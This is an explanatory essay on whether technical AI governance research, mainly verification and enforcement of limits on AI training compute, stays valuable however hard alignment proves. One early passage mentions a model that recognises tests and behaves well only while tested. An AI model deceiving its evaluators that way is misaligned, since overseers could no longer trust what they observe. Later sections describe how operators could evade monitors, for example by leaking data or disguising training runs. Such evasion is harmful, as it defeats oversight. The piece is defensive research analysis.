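# Does technical AI governance research keep its value whether alignment is easy, hard or impossible?

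## Alignment difficulty and technical governance research

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Technical AI governance research is scientific and engineering work that helps governments and other bodies set rules for AI, check whether developers follow them, and enforce them. Funders and researchers have to choose how much effort to give each, and the sensible split seems to depend on how hard alignment will turn out to be, which nobody knows. Work that is worth doing at any level of difficulty would avoid this problem, and research on verifying and enforcing limits on AI may be such work.

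Alignment is difficult because developers correct a model by looking at what it does and rewarding good behaviour, which works only as long as they can tell good from bad. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from the maker of the Claude models, illustrates this with chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's.

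In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, divides the problem into two tasks. "Outer alignment" means overseeing systems smarter than the overseer. "Inner alignment" means making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that its good behaviour carries over to situations nobody can check. Hubinger thought most models of the time were pretty well aligned, but he was still worried because people could still read and judge what those models did, and the hard version of either task begins when they no longer can. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, makes much the same point in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, saying that the field is still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Good results so far are therefore compatible with alignment being either easy or very hard.

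### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's statement cuts the range of possible difficulty into three, and for each the company set out what it would do.

In the easy scenario, which Anthropic calls "optimistic", existing techniques are already largely enough for alignment. Anthropic named reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly, and constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the rating by a written set of principles. There is then very little chance of a catastrophe from safety failures. The remaining risks are deliberate misuse, the effects of automation, and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic expected its alignment work to matter less in this scenario, where it would mostly bring useful applications sooner, and said it might turn to helping policymakers with the structural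 risks.

In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a plausible outcome, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic saw its main job here as identifying the risks, then finding and spreading safe ways to train powerful systems. It expected safety research to make the most difference in this scenario, though it thought the difficulty could vary widely. At the easier end, it expected steady improvements to methods like constitutional AI to help a great deal. At the harder end, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing from its internals, seemed the most promising approach.

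In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control an AI system broadly more capable than themselves or dictate its values, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's role would then be to collect evidence that safety techniques don't work and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could act to prevent the development of dangerous AI. Anthropic also described a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the right course might be to halt AI progress while putting great effort into safety research.

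In the easy scenario, Anthropic would assist policymakers. In the pessimistic one, it would supply evidence to institutions that would then have to stop others from building dangerous AI. Neither job is alignment research, and the second depends on the institutions having some means of stopping anyone.

Anthropic also warned in the statement that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes even very demanding tests could be aligned, or it could be capable enough to recognise the tests and behave well for as long as they last. Anthropic thought that telling these cases apart was "merely very difficult" with interpretability and nearly impossible with other approaches. Its rule was to keep acting as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until there was sufficient evidence against it. Anyone who waits for the scenario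 to become obvious before deciding what to fund may therefore find out too late.

### Difficulty as a distribution

In a 2023 Twitter thread, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, described alignment difficulty on a finer scale than easy, hard and impossible. His scale runs continuously from trivial to impossible, and its reference points include making a steam engine work, the Apollo programme, and solving P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A person's uncertainty about alignment is then a probability curve over that scale, high where they think the true difficulty probably lies. Safety research progresses from the easy end, and each new method that succeeds handles slightly harder scenarios.

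Let *F(d)* be the probability that the true difficulty is *d* or less, and let *m* be the hardest level that existing methods can handle. The chance that existing methods are enough is *F(m)*. A new method that raises that level from *m* to *m* + Δ adds *F(m + Δ) − F(m)* to this chance. The gain from more alignment research therefore depends on how likely it is that the true difficulty is just above *m*. The new method isn't needed if the true difficulty is *m* or less, and no method will work if alignment is impossible.

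*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) gives rough estimates, made by language models, of the labour behind each landmark on the difficulty scale. Steam engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and Apollo, including the rocketry that led up to it, took roughly three and a half million. P versus NP has taken perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 so far and remains unsolved. The scale therefore roughly tracks the amount of work up to Apollo, and beyond that it tracks how much the problem depends on a new kind of idea that funding can't produce on demand. This matters for the intermediate scenario, which assumes that a large enough effort will produce progress.

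Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) divides the range of possible alignment difficulty into ten levels and defines each by the technique that would be just sufficient to align AI.

- At levels 1 to 3, training on observed behaviour is enough. Alignment comes nearly for free at level 1, RLHF suffices at level 2 and constitutional AI at level 3.
- At levels 4 to 7, a system can earn perfect marks from human judges and still be misaligned. Developers need AI-assisted oversight, then interpretability, and finally experiments on dangerous systems that they can still contain.
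- At levels 8 and 9, abilities arrive too suddenly for experiments to help. Only theory worked out in advance will do, or the abandonment of deep learning altogether.
- At level 10, alignment is impossible in principle.

The levels rank difficulty but don't measure how much harder each level is than the one before. Martin guessed that the steps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are much bigger than the others.

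Olah advised pushing the margin outward by backing any method that would reduce risk in some scenarios and would otherwise go undeveloped. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), a follow-up to Martin's scale, raises a serious objection. If the true difficulty is high, better RLHF may make a system more useful and better behaved on the surface while leaving the underlying fault in place. In that case, the new method has made things worse. In the notation above, a step from *m* to *m* + Δ can do harm if the true difficulty is greater than *m* + Δ. How much weight this objection deserves depends on where one's own curve is high, and people disagree about that.

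### Two senses of "impossible"

"Alignment is impossible" can mean that no amount of time would be enough to solve it, or that there isn't enough time. These two cases call for different policies.

The closest thing to a proof that alignment is impossible in principle comes from the theory of computation. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) imagined a verifier, a program that reads the code of any AI model and correctly reports whether the model's outputs will always satisfy some fixed test of alignment. They then described a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. If the result is "aligned", the model gives a forbidden output on at least one input, and if the result is "misaligned", it gives only permitted outputs. The verifier is wrong either way, so no such verifier can exist. The argument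 applies Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs compute.

The word "arbitrary" matters because Melo and colleagues also show that developers could still build systems with proven properties, by starting from components that have those properties and combining them only in ways that preserve them. A simpler construction takes any model that is certain to finish its computation, runs the test on each output, and replaces any output that fails with a harmless one. The hard part is then writing a test that captures what people want, which the theorem doesn't address. Other work on impossibility has the same limits. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed the known theorems and concluded that they rule out 100% guarantees of security, and that some are too specific to apply widely. Großmann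 (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use, but grants that the computational results describe worst cases and that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable. The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that alignment is certain to fail, so impossibility in that strong sense remains an open hypothesis.

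If it were true, though, more years of research on the same kind of system would not help. People would have to build a different kind of system, one that can be proved safe, or never build the dangerous kind.

*AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states the other sense most clearly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote it, is among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, but he says he is not claiming that alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He argues that researchers without that textbook can't learn from repeated failures as they usually would, because the first serious failure with a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone.

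On this view, alignment research needs more time, so the fitting response is a temporary halt. MIRI now calls for stopping AI development until someone solves the alignment problem. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would likewise stay in force until the conditions around AI development are no longer catastrophically dangerous. Anthropic's "near-pessimistic" case also fits this view. The purpose of the halt is to give alignment research time to succeed, whereas that research would be pointless if alignment were impossible regardless of the time available.

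A finding that alignment is impossible would also persuade people more easily than a shortage of time to solve it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted in Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), sees no strong evidence that alignment is impossible, but says such a finding would help because nobody wants to build an unaligned system and everyone could more easily agree not to. If the problem were only a shortage of time, there would be no such finding, and a developer who thought its own methods were nearly ready would have a reason to carry on.

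### Technical governance research

Holding developers to either kind of agreement requires tools, and building them is part of technical AI governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), an attempt to map the field, defines it as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. "Technical" covers the physical sciences, mathematics and engineering, and "governance" covers the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI.

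They think such work can help in several ways. It can show where a rule is needed, as when someone tracking progress in video generation foresees a problem with deepfakes. It can give decision-makers better information for comparing rules. And it can provide ways to carry out a rule, such as methods that let an outside auditor test a model thoroughly without seeing its internals.

The survey arranges the open problems in a grid. The rows are six capacities: assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation (turning legal or ethical aims into concrete technical requirements) and ecosystem monitoring. The columns are the things a rule might apply to: data, computing hardware, models and algorithms, and deployment. The survey distinguishes technical governance work from alignment by its aim, since governance work doesn't try to improve the safety of AI systems directly. For example,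 a tamper-resistant chip doesn't change the behaviour of the model running on it, but it may let a regulator hold the chip's owner to a limit.

Only the parts of the grid that deal with verification and enforcement matter here. Verification means establishing whether a developer or state is following a rule without relying on its word. In the grid, it includes checking where chips are, what computations they have run, and what data went into a model. Enforcement means preventing, stopping or punishing breaches. The grid has no separate row for enforcement, and its technical side falls mostly under security, as hardware that resists tampering or restricts what its owner can compute.

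Evaluation is different from verification, although the same people often do both. An evaluation measures what a model can do, for example whether it gives real help to someone making a pathogen. Verification would establish whether a company had trained such a model after agreeing not to. Lobbying means trying to get governments to adopt a rule, and law determines what the rule says, who has authority under it, and what the penalties are for breaking it.

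Enforcement is partly a technical problem and partly a matter of law and diplomacy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists what states could do about a serious violation: stop complying themselves, impose sanctions or export controls, withdraw security guarantees, launch cyber or physical attacks, and use technical enforcement mechanisms if any are available. Technical research can supply only the last of these, though it can also supply the evidence a government would use to decide on the others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, similarly includes monitoring and verification among its research questions but marks the question of how governments should respond to violations as best suited to the US government.

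Technical governance research can be narrow in scope. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by members of the same MIRI team, examines how inspectors could check that nobody is doing research that an international agreement forbids. It leaves open what the agreement should forbid. That is a political and scientific choice, and the verification methods are meant to work whatever the signatories choose.

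Demand for ways to verify a pause no longer comes only from people who want AI development stopped. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research can keep up (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Fortune (2026) reported the company's condition that several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to stop on the same terms. A lab that accepts such a deal needs some way to know that its rivals have stopped. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same point about states, where slowing down gives both sides time for safety work but only verification can assure each that the other is keeping to the deal.

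Reuel and colleagues write that solving every problem in the grid would still not solve AI governance. Many of the tools they list are hypothetical, and they don't claim that anyone can build them. Some could be used for bad ends as easily as good ones. For example, hardware that reports on a company's largest training runs could also report on people using the same chips for legitimate purposes.

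### The claim

The claim that technical governance research keeps its value however hard alignment is requires the work to be worth more than next to nothing in every plausible scenario. It need not be the best use of effort in every scenario, or even in most. If alignment is easy, AI systems do what their users want, and some users want to do harm. Martin observes that misuse is a relatively bigger problem the easier alignment is. Research on verification and enforcement is supposed to keep its value in this scenario by curbing misuse and slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities to more people, companies and states. If alignment is impossible, whether in principle or in the time available, alignment research will not make the dangerous systems safe before someone builds them, and enforced limits on building them may be the only way to reduce the danger. If alignment is achievable but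 takes a great effort, one more alignment researcher may well do more good than one more person working on verification, though the second would still do some.

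## How verification and enforcement of AI limits work

Suppose several states agree to ban undeclared training runs above a set amount of compute. Compute is processing power, measured here in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an addition or multiplication. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would restrict the scale of training in a similar way, and laws have already used such thresholds. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until the government revoked it in January 2025.

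The number of operations used in training is easy to estimate from a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Running a model over *T* tokens (fragments of words) takes about 2*NT* operations, where *N* is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers the model uses for each token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as many operations, so the total is about 6*NT*. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore crosses the EU's threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

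Developers currently report their own compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check whether a reported figure was accurate or whether a developer had reported every training run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 study by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, splits verification into four tasks. Inspectors need to confirm that declared work happened as described, that it complies with the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that nobody is running a hidden data centre. A violator would exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If they have a 99% chance of catching a breach in three of the tasks and a 30% chance in the fourth, their chance of catching that violator is about 30%.

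### Finding and registering the chips

A training run above 10²⁶ FLOP typically uses thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), for months. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that verifiable controls are easier to put on chips than on data or algorithms because chips are physical objects.

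The simplest register gives each chip a hard-to-fake identity at the factory. Inspectors then check the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture until destruction. MIRI's *Summary* of its team's earlier study of verification compares this to the START nuclear treaty. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and leave cameras behind. States could begin almost immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in.

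Servers at known places can also check where a chip is by sending it messages and timing the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server, and measurements from several servers narrow down the region. The chip must sign each reply with a secret key stored inside it. MIRI warns that current chips can't reliably protect such a key from a well-resourced attacker, so for now the method suits cooperative owners better than hostile states.

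Older chips are harder to register than new ones. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA, the leading maker, shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. They think inspectors could perhaps trace where many existing chips are and who owns them, but an unknown number would remain unregistered.

Customers who rent chips are easier to follow. To bill customers, cloud companies already record how many chip-hours each one buys, the type of chip and how the chips connect. Ansari rates these records as usable today. A provider could add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at some fraction of the limit without looking at the customer's data. But one provider can't see what the customer rents elsewhere, so providers would have to share totals.

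To look for hidden data centres, states can use satellite and infrared images, records from suppliers of power and cooling equipment, and tips from the public. The International Atomic Energy Agency also visits nuclear facilities during construction to check for secret rooms. Baker and colleagues treat all of these methods as supplements because none would reliably find a well-hidden site. They rely more on tracking chips and on the number of people who would have to keep the secret.

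### Declaring the work

Owners then have to declare what their chips do. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, a declaration covers the code, the training data, the finished model and some intermediate results. These are an AI company's most valuable secrets, so inspectors would test them without reading them directly, using technology that reveals only a narrow answer, such as whether a run followed the rules.

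Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (17 November 2026) sets out a detailed format for declarations. Their rule differs from the one in the example. They want AI companies to slow down by moving compute away from "capabilities" work, meaning anything that helps make models more capable. In their illustration, the share of compute going to capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

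Each company would log every computing job in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the time, the responsible person or account, and for most jobs the model and data. The company would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects not counted as capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish it where false figures would have serious consequences, such as in their financial filings.

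The example rule needs less sorting, because a company would only have to report the FLOP for each training run, without judging what the run was for. But the company would still have to log nearly everything else, because inspectors can't use a list of declared runs unless they can also see what the remaining chips were doing.

### Checking declared work

Inspectors need records that the operator can't alter later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a data centre. A device computes a hash of the data, a short string of digits that identifies it. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from the hash.

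The device sits on the cables between the data centre and the outside world. It replaces the technical labels on each packet of data with random values and sends the packets out on a fixed schedule, so that neither the labels nor the timing can easily carry a hidden message. To generate the random values, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines them. The device then hashes the content and sends the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the content.

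The operator also needs to know that the inspectors are getting only hashes. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator its own copy of everything sent to the inspectors. Other splitters let the inspectors check the operator's equipment, so neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied.

Later, the inspectors choose some hashes and ask for the data behind them. The operator sends that data to a secured facility, where a computer confirms that it matches the hashes and re-runs the work. If the operator had secretly trained a model and sent it out through the cables, the outgoing data would not match any declared work.

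This is still only a design. It detects results being taken out of the data centre, so it would miss a secret model that stayed inside, and it works only if inspectors can ensure that data has no other way out. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The largest gap they found is that AI models' answers vary slightly for reasons inspectors have not been able to check. They estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second through this variation, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days.

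*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) closed much of this gap. The paper won the best-paper award at a workshop on technical AI governance, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its team's six papers there. It covers inference, which means running a model after training. When two computers run the same model on the same input, the results often differ in the last few digits. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order of the additions depends on the chip and the software. Inspectors who re-run declared work have therefore had to accept an approximate match.

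Cankaya found that most of this variation isn't random. Repeated runs gave identical results when he fixed the type of chip, the model, the software, the way the model was spread across chips, and the number of requests processed together. The exceptions came from a few pieces of software in which different parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Of the five conditions, only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment, so the operator has little extra to record.

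He then wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on ordinary processors. He tested it on a small language model, Qwen 3 4B, and all 71 million intermediate values he compared from one part of the model matched those from real GPUs. An inspector could therefore check an operator's answers exactly without owning the same chips.

Nobody needs to re-run everything. If an operator has falsified a fraction *p* of its records and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

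*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsified one record in a thousand. The total number of records hardly affects this chance, so checking a huge data centre takes little more work than checking a small one. Cankaya's figures, with his tenfold allowance for the slowness of imitation, imply that 3,200 checks a day would need about 30 server processors for requests of average length. His most demanding case, with ten times as many checks and much longer requests, would need nearly 3,000 processors.

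These results cover inference, but the example rule is about training. Training uses more of the software that adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers can choose alternatives that don't. For now, inspectors would have to re-run random segments of a training run from saved copies of the model and look for an approximate match. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors also need to rule out a record fabricated to pass the test, and it isn't clear which extra tests would be sufficient. Exact checks on inference still help indirectly, because if an operator declares that most of its chips were answering customers' questions, inspectors can now test that claim much more strictly.

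### Catching undeclared training

Re-running a sample of recorded work can't reveal work that nobody recorded. To find that, inspectors can compare the declared work with everything the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues suggest using sensors on the chips, such as power meters, and looking for three signs of undeclared work: declared jobs that seem slower than they should be, chips that use more power than those jobs need, and detailed power patterns that don't fit the declared work.

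How well this enforces a limit depends on the margin of error. If the chips can perform *C* operations a second and inspectors can't account for a fraction *u* of them, up to *uCt* operations could go unnoticed over a time *t*. The limit is secure only if *uCt* is less than the threshold.

Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not hold up under the pressure of a real slowdown, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to show easily whether a company had cut its capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%. But an error of that size is much too large for enforcing the example rule. If the 6% applies to all of a company's compute and the company has a million chips, inspectors can't be sure what 60,000 of them are doing. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, roughly what an NVIDIA H100 can sustain in training, those chips would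 reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks. Compute accounting can therefore help limit the share of compute that goes to an activity, but inspectors need a more specific method to detect a single large run.

One possibility is to recognise training by its effects on the chip. In April 2026, Ansari noted that software could already identify AI training with 95% accuracy when customers cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested it against people trying to hide what they were doing. Two months later, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reported such a test.

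One classifier reads nine measurements that NVIDIA chips already provide, once a second. These include how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, clock speeds and the flow of data in and out. None of them shows the model or its data. The classifier can still recognise training because the backward pass makes training take about three times as much computation, and therefore energy, as inference on the same number of tokens.

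Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as scientific simulations and video rendering, on nine GPU models. A classifier for detecting training, given 30 seconds of measurements at a time, was right in 98.2% of cases. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. On GPU models it had not been trained on, it was at least 99% accurate for undisguised work.

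They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the classifier. It was right 92.2% of the time on average when tested on kinds of disguise it had not seen. It did worst, at 43% to 87%, when the people hiding the training had studied an earlier version of the classifier. It did best, at 99.6% or more, when the training was spread over several GPUs. That is encouraging because any run large enough to break the example rule would need thousands of GPUs, but the largest machines in the experiment had only eight.

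A false alarm rate of 3% is also high for a large data centre. If 10,000 chips were running only inference, the classifier might flag about 300 of them at any moment. A real training run would set off alarms on many connected chips for weeks, so inspectors could look for that pattern and ignore isolated alarms. They would also have to add up the chip-hours, because the rule limits the amount of training and the classifier only detects that training is happening.

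The measurements also have to be genuine. A cloud company monitoring its customers can trust the readings because it controls the machines, but a state monitoring a rival would need hardware that protects the readings from tampering and signs them before they leave the chip. Rahman and Tajdari say their work turns a machine learning problem into a hardware security problem, which nobody has solved.

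### People as a source of evidence

Large training runs also involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, and neither list necessarily includes those who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues propose that staff be able to see some of what their employer has declared, in confidence, so they can notice if it's false. Regular private meetings with inspectors would make staff harder to silence, and anonymous reporting and financial rewards would encourage them to speak.

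Interviews can reveal a breach even when the people interviewed have agreed to lie, because they may contradict one another or the records. Inspectors can protect unrelated secrets by keeping to a narrow list of agreed questions. National intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the other side's cooperation, although they may be unwilling to share what they find.

How well these measures would work is hard to predict because it depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal they are. The measures will also become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work and fewer people need to know. But states could start straight away with whistleblower protections, which MIRI says are easy to introduce and need no technical research.

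Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers, each of which could in principle check the whole rule by itself.

| Layer | What it can detect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data that a chip used, from signed records | Inspectors may not trust the chip's maker, and flaws are hard to repair after manufacture |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | The best positions for taps need redesigned hardware |
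| Power meters and other sensors | More computation than the declared work needs | Measurements are imprecise, and inspectors need trusted computers to re-run work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Breaches that staff know about | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Accounts that don't agree with one another or with the records | Depends on how well people can lie |
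| National intelligence | Signs of a breach that the other side has not disclosed | Other countries may not be able to check the evidence |

Several imperfect layers of verification can be much better than one. If three layers each have an even chance of catching a breach, and they fail for unrelated reasons, at least one will catch it seven times out of eight. Layers that rely on people are useful because they tend to fail for different reasons from the technical ones. For example, someone who tampers with a sensor usually needs helpers, any of whom might report it.

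### Responding to a breach

Most alarms will be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, then demand more intrusive checks there. If doubts remain, they could demand a temporary shutdown of the cluster or impose a partial penalty. An operator that refuses to cooperate must not benefit from the lack of evidence, so the agreement could treat refusal itself as a breach, much as nuclear inspectors presume that a state blocking them has something to hide.

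States also have to decide who is responsible for a breach. A customer may have misled its cloud company, or a company may have acted without its government's knowledge. One solution is to require companies to report breaches on their machines and governments to report breaches on their territory. A government that could easily have noticed a breach and reported nothing would then share the blame.

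The IAEA reports apparent nuclear breaches and leaves punishment to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. An AI agreement could work the same way, with states responding through sanctions or other political measures. Whichever response they choose, inspectors have to confirm a breach during the training run, which takes months, because the operator already has the model once the run ends.

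Hardware could enforce limits faster. Under a proposal called offline licensing, a chip works at full capacity only while it has a valid licence, a short message signed by an authorised body. In one design that Ansari describes, the licence covers a fixed amount of computation, which the chip counts down as it works. When that runs out, the owner needs another licence, which the authority can withhold during an investigation. The design's 10,000 small security blocks per chip would together take up less than 1% of the area of an H100.

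Whoever controls the licences could abuse them, for instance by shutting down a rival's hospitals or businesses along with its AI laboratories. Baker and colleagues mention two safeguards: requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the operator issue its own licences while inspectors monitor how many it issues. The second gives up the power to stop a run, but states are more likely to accept it.

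This is also one of the least developed parts of the field. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most, including counters inside chips and built-in enforcement, were the furthest from use. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such counters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If that is right and work began now, a treaty could not rely on the counters until about the middle of 2032 at the earliest. Ansari argues that the standard should be hardware that shows signs of tampering, as with nuclear inspections, rather than hardware nobody can tamper with, which he considers unrealistic.

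### Assurance and secrecy

States may reject a verification system because it reveals too much. An essay in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, considers a US-China agreement almost the same as the example rule, with advance declaration and monitoring of every training run above a threshold. Its author argues that each extra bit of assurance may expose something of strategic value, and that better technology won't necessarily help.

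The essay uses the 1963 attempt to ban nuclear tests as a precedent. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have had to visit the site. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the US wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept and how much spying to risk, not the results of a technical calculation. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

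How difficult inspection is depends on what is being inspected. A missile silo is large, fixed and has one purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory using it may hold valuable secrets unrelated to weapons. AI data centres fall somewhere in between because they are large and fixed, but the same chips may be used for customer services, permitted research and military work. An inspector checking that no run exceeded the limit might also learn how quickly a country can bring its chips together, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work.

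AI can make this worse, because software that is better at finding a forbidden run in the data is also better at finding other information there. A rival could store harmless-looking records and analyse them years later with tools that don't exist yet.

The technical reply is to build checks that never reveal the secrets. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, inspectors receive only hashes. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier works without access to a model or its training data. A secured facility could re-run declared work and report only "pass" or "fail". The operator would watch the exits, and the inspectors would control the machines. Harack and colleagues want states to build a shared data centre of this kind, verified by both sides, that can run tests on either side's secrets.

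These methods work well for protecting a model, a dataset or a piece of code. They do less to address the concern in the War on the Rocks essay, which is mostly about patterns of activity. A second-by-second record of power and memory use contains no code, but it could show when a laboratory runs its big experiments and how often its machines break down. Processing those records inside the shared facility would help, since the other side would see only the verdict. Even so, states would have to reveal where their chips are and roughly how many they have. That may be tolerable, since the US and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The essay's test is whether an inspected state can confirm for itself what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. According to the essay, it is still a guess whether AI monitoring can meet that test against a hostile state.

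### What exists so far

Exact re-running of inference and the training classifier have the most experimental support. Both exist as software and have worked on real chips, but only in small experiments by researchers who controlled the machines. The device for hashing a data centre's traffic and Dean and Larsen's reporting scheme exist only as designs.

Two companies are now trying to build larger systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot that uses network taps to record the work of a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs and then re-runs the work to check it. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to break Lucid's methods, has the final say over the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. That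 is a better test than having developers attack their own methods, but both pilots are much smaller than the data centres that a treaty would cover.

The UK's AI Security Institute has also tried some of the methods for protecting secrets, working with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group, on safety tests in which the chip's own security features keep the model and the test questions confidential. Those features may not withstand an attack by a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of this kind of technology.

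Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of devices that would monitor chips from outside, and another $2 million to $10 million expected from a 2025 programme. They found that most of the problems on their list were getting little or no attention as of early 2025. They expect people to be able to get around the technical layers until there is much more progress.

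Harack and colleagues also judged that states could not yet verify rules on what happens inside data centres, but they were more hopeful about the future, and thought states probably could after a few years of intense work. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, with training spread over many small sites, algorithms improving rapidly, and military and intelligence agencies using the same AI under strict secrecy. Their plan needs special-purpose monitoring hardware in every relevant data centre as well as the shared facility. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expected even five years of serious work to allow only limited verification.

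Their forecast period begins only when states make that effort. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues are still asking how the two countries could develop methods that both would trust. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that the mechanisms differ in maturity. They want more research, testing and discussion with governments and affected companies before either country settles on a practical arrangement.

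## What it means for research to be robust across scenarios

People don't agree on how likely alignment is to be easy. Decision researchers call this deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, a summary of their work at the RAND Corporation, say it occurs when decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. They recommend robust strategies, which perform well over a wide range of futures, instead of the best strategy for the likeliest future. But "perform well" has more than one meaning, and which one you choose can change the decision.

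### Four meanings of "robust"

Let *V(a, s)* be the value of choosing option *a* when the true scenario is *s*. Option *a* could count as robust in any of four senses.

- It is best in every scenario if *V(a, s)* ≥ *V(b, s)* for every other option *b* and every scenario *s*.
- It is best on average if it has the highest Σ *p(s)V(a, s)*, where *p(s)* is the probability of scenario *s*.
- It is best in the worst case if its lowest value across the scenarios is higher than the lowest value of any other option.
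- It has the smallest maximum regret if its largest regret across the scenarios is smaller than that of any other option. Regret is the gap between what *a* yields in a scenario and what the best option for that scenario would have yielded.

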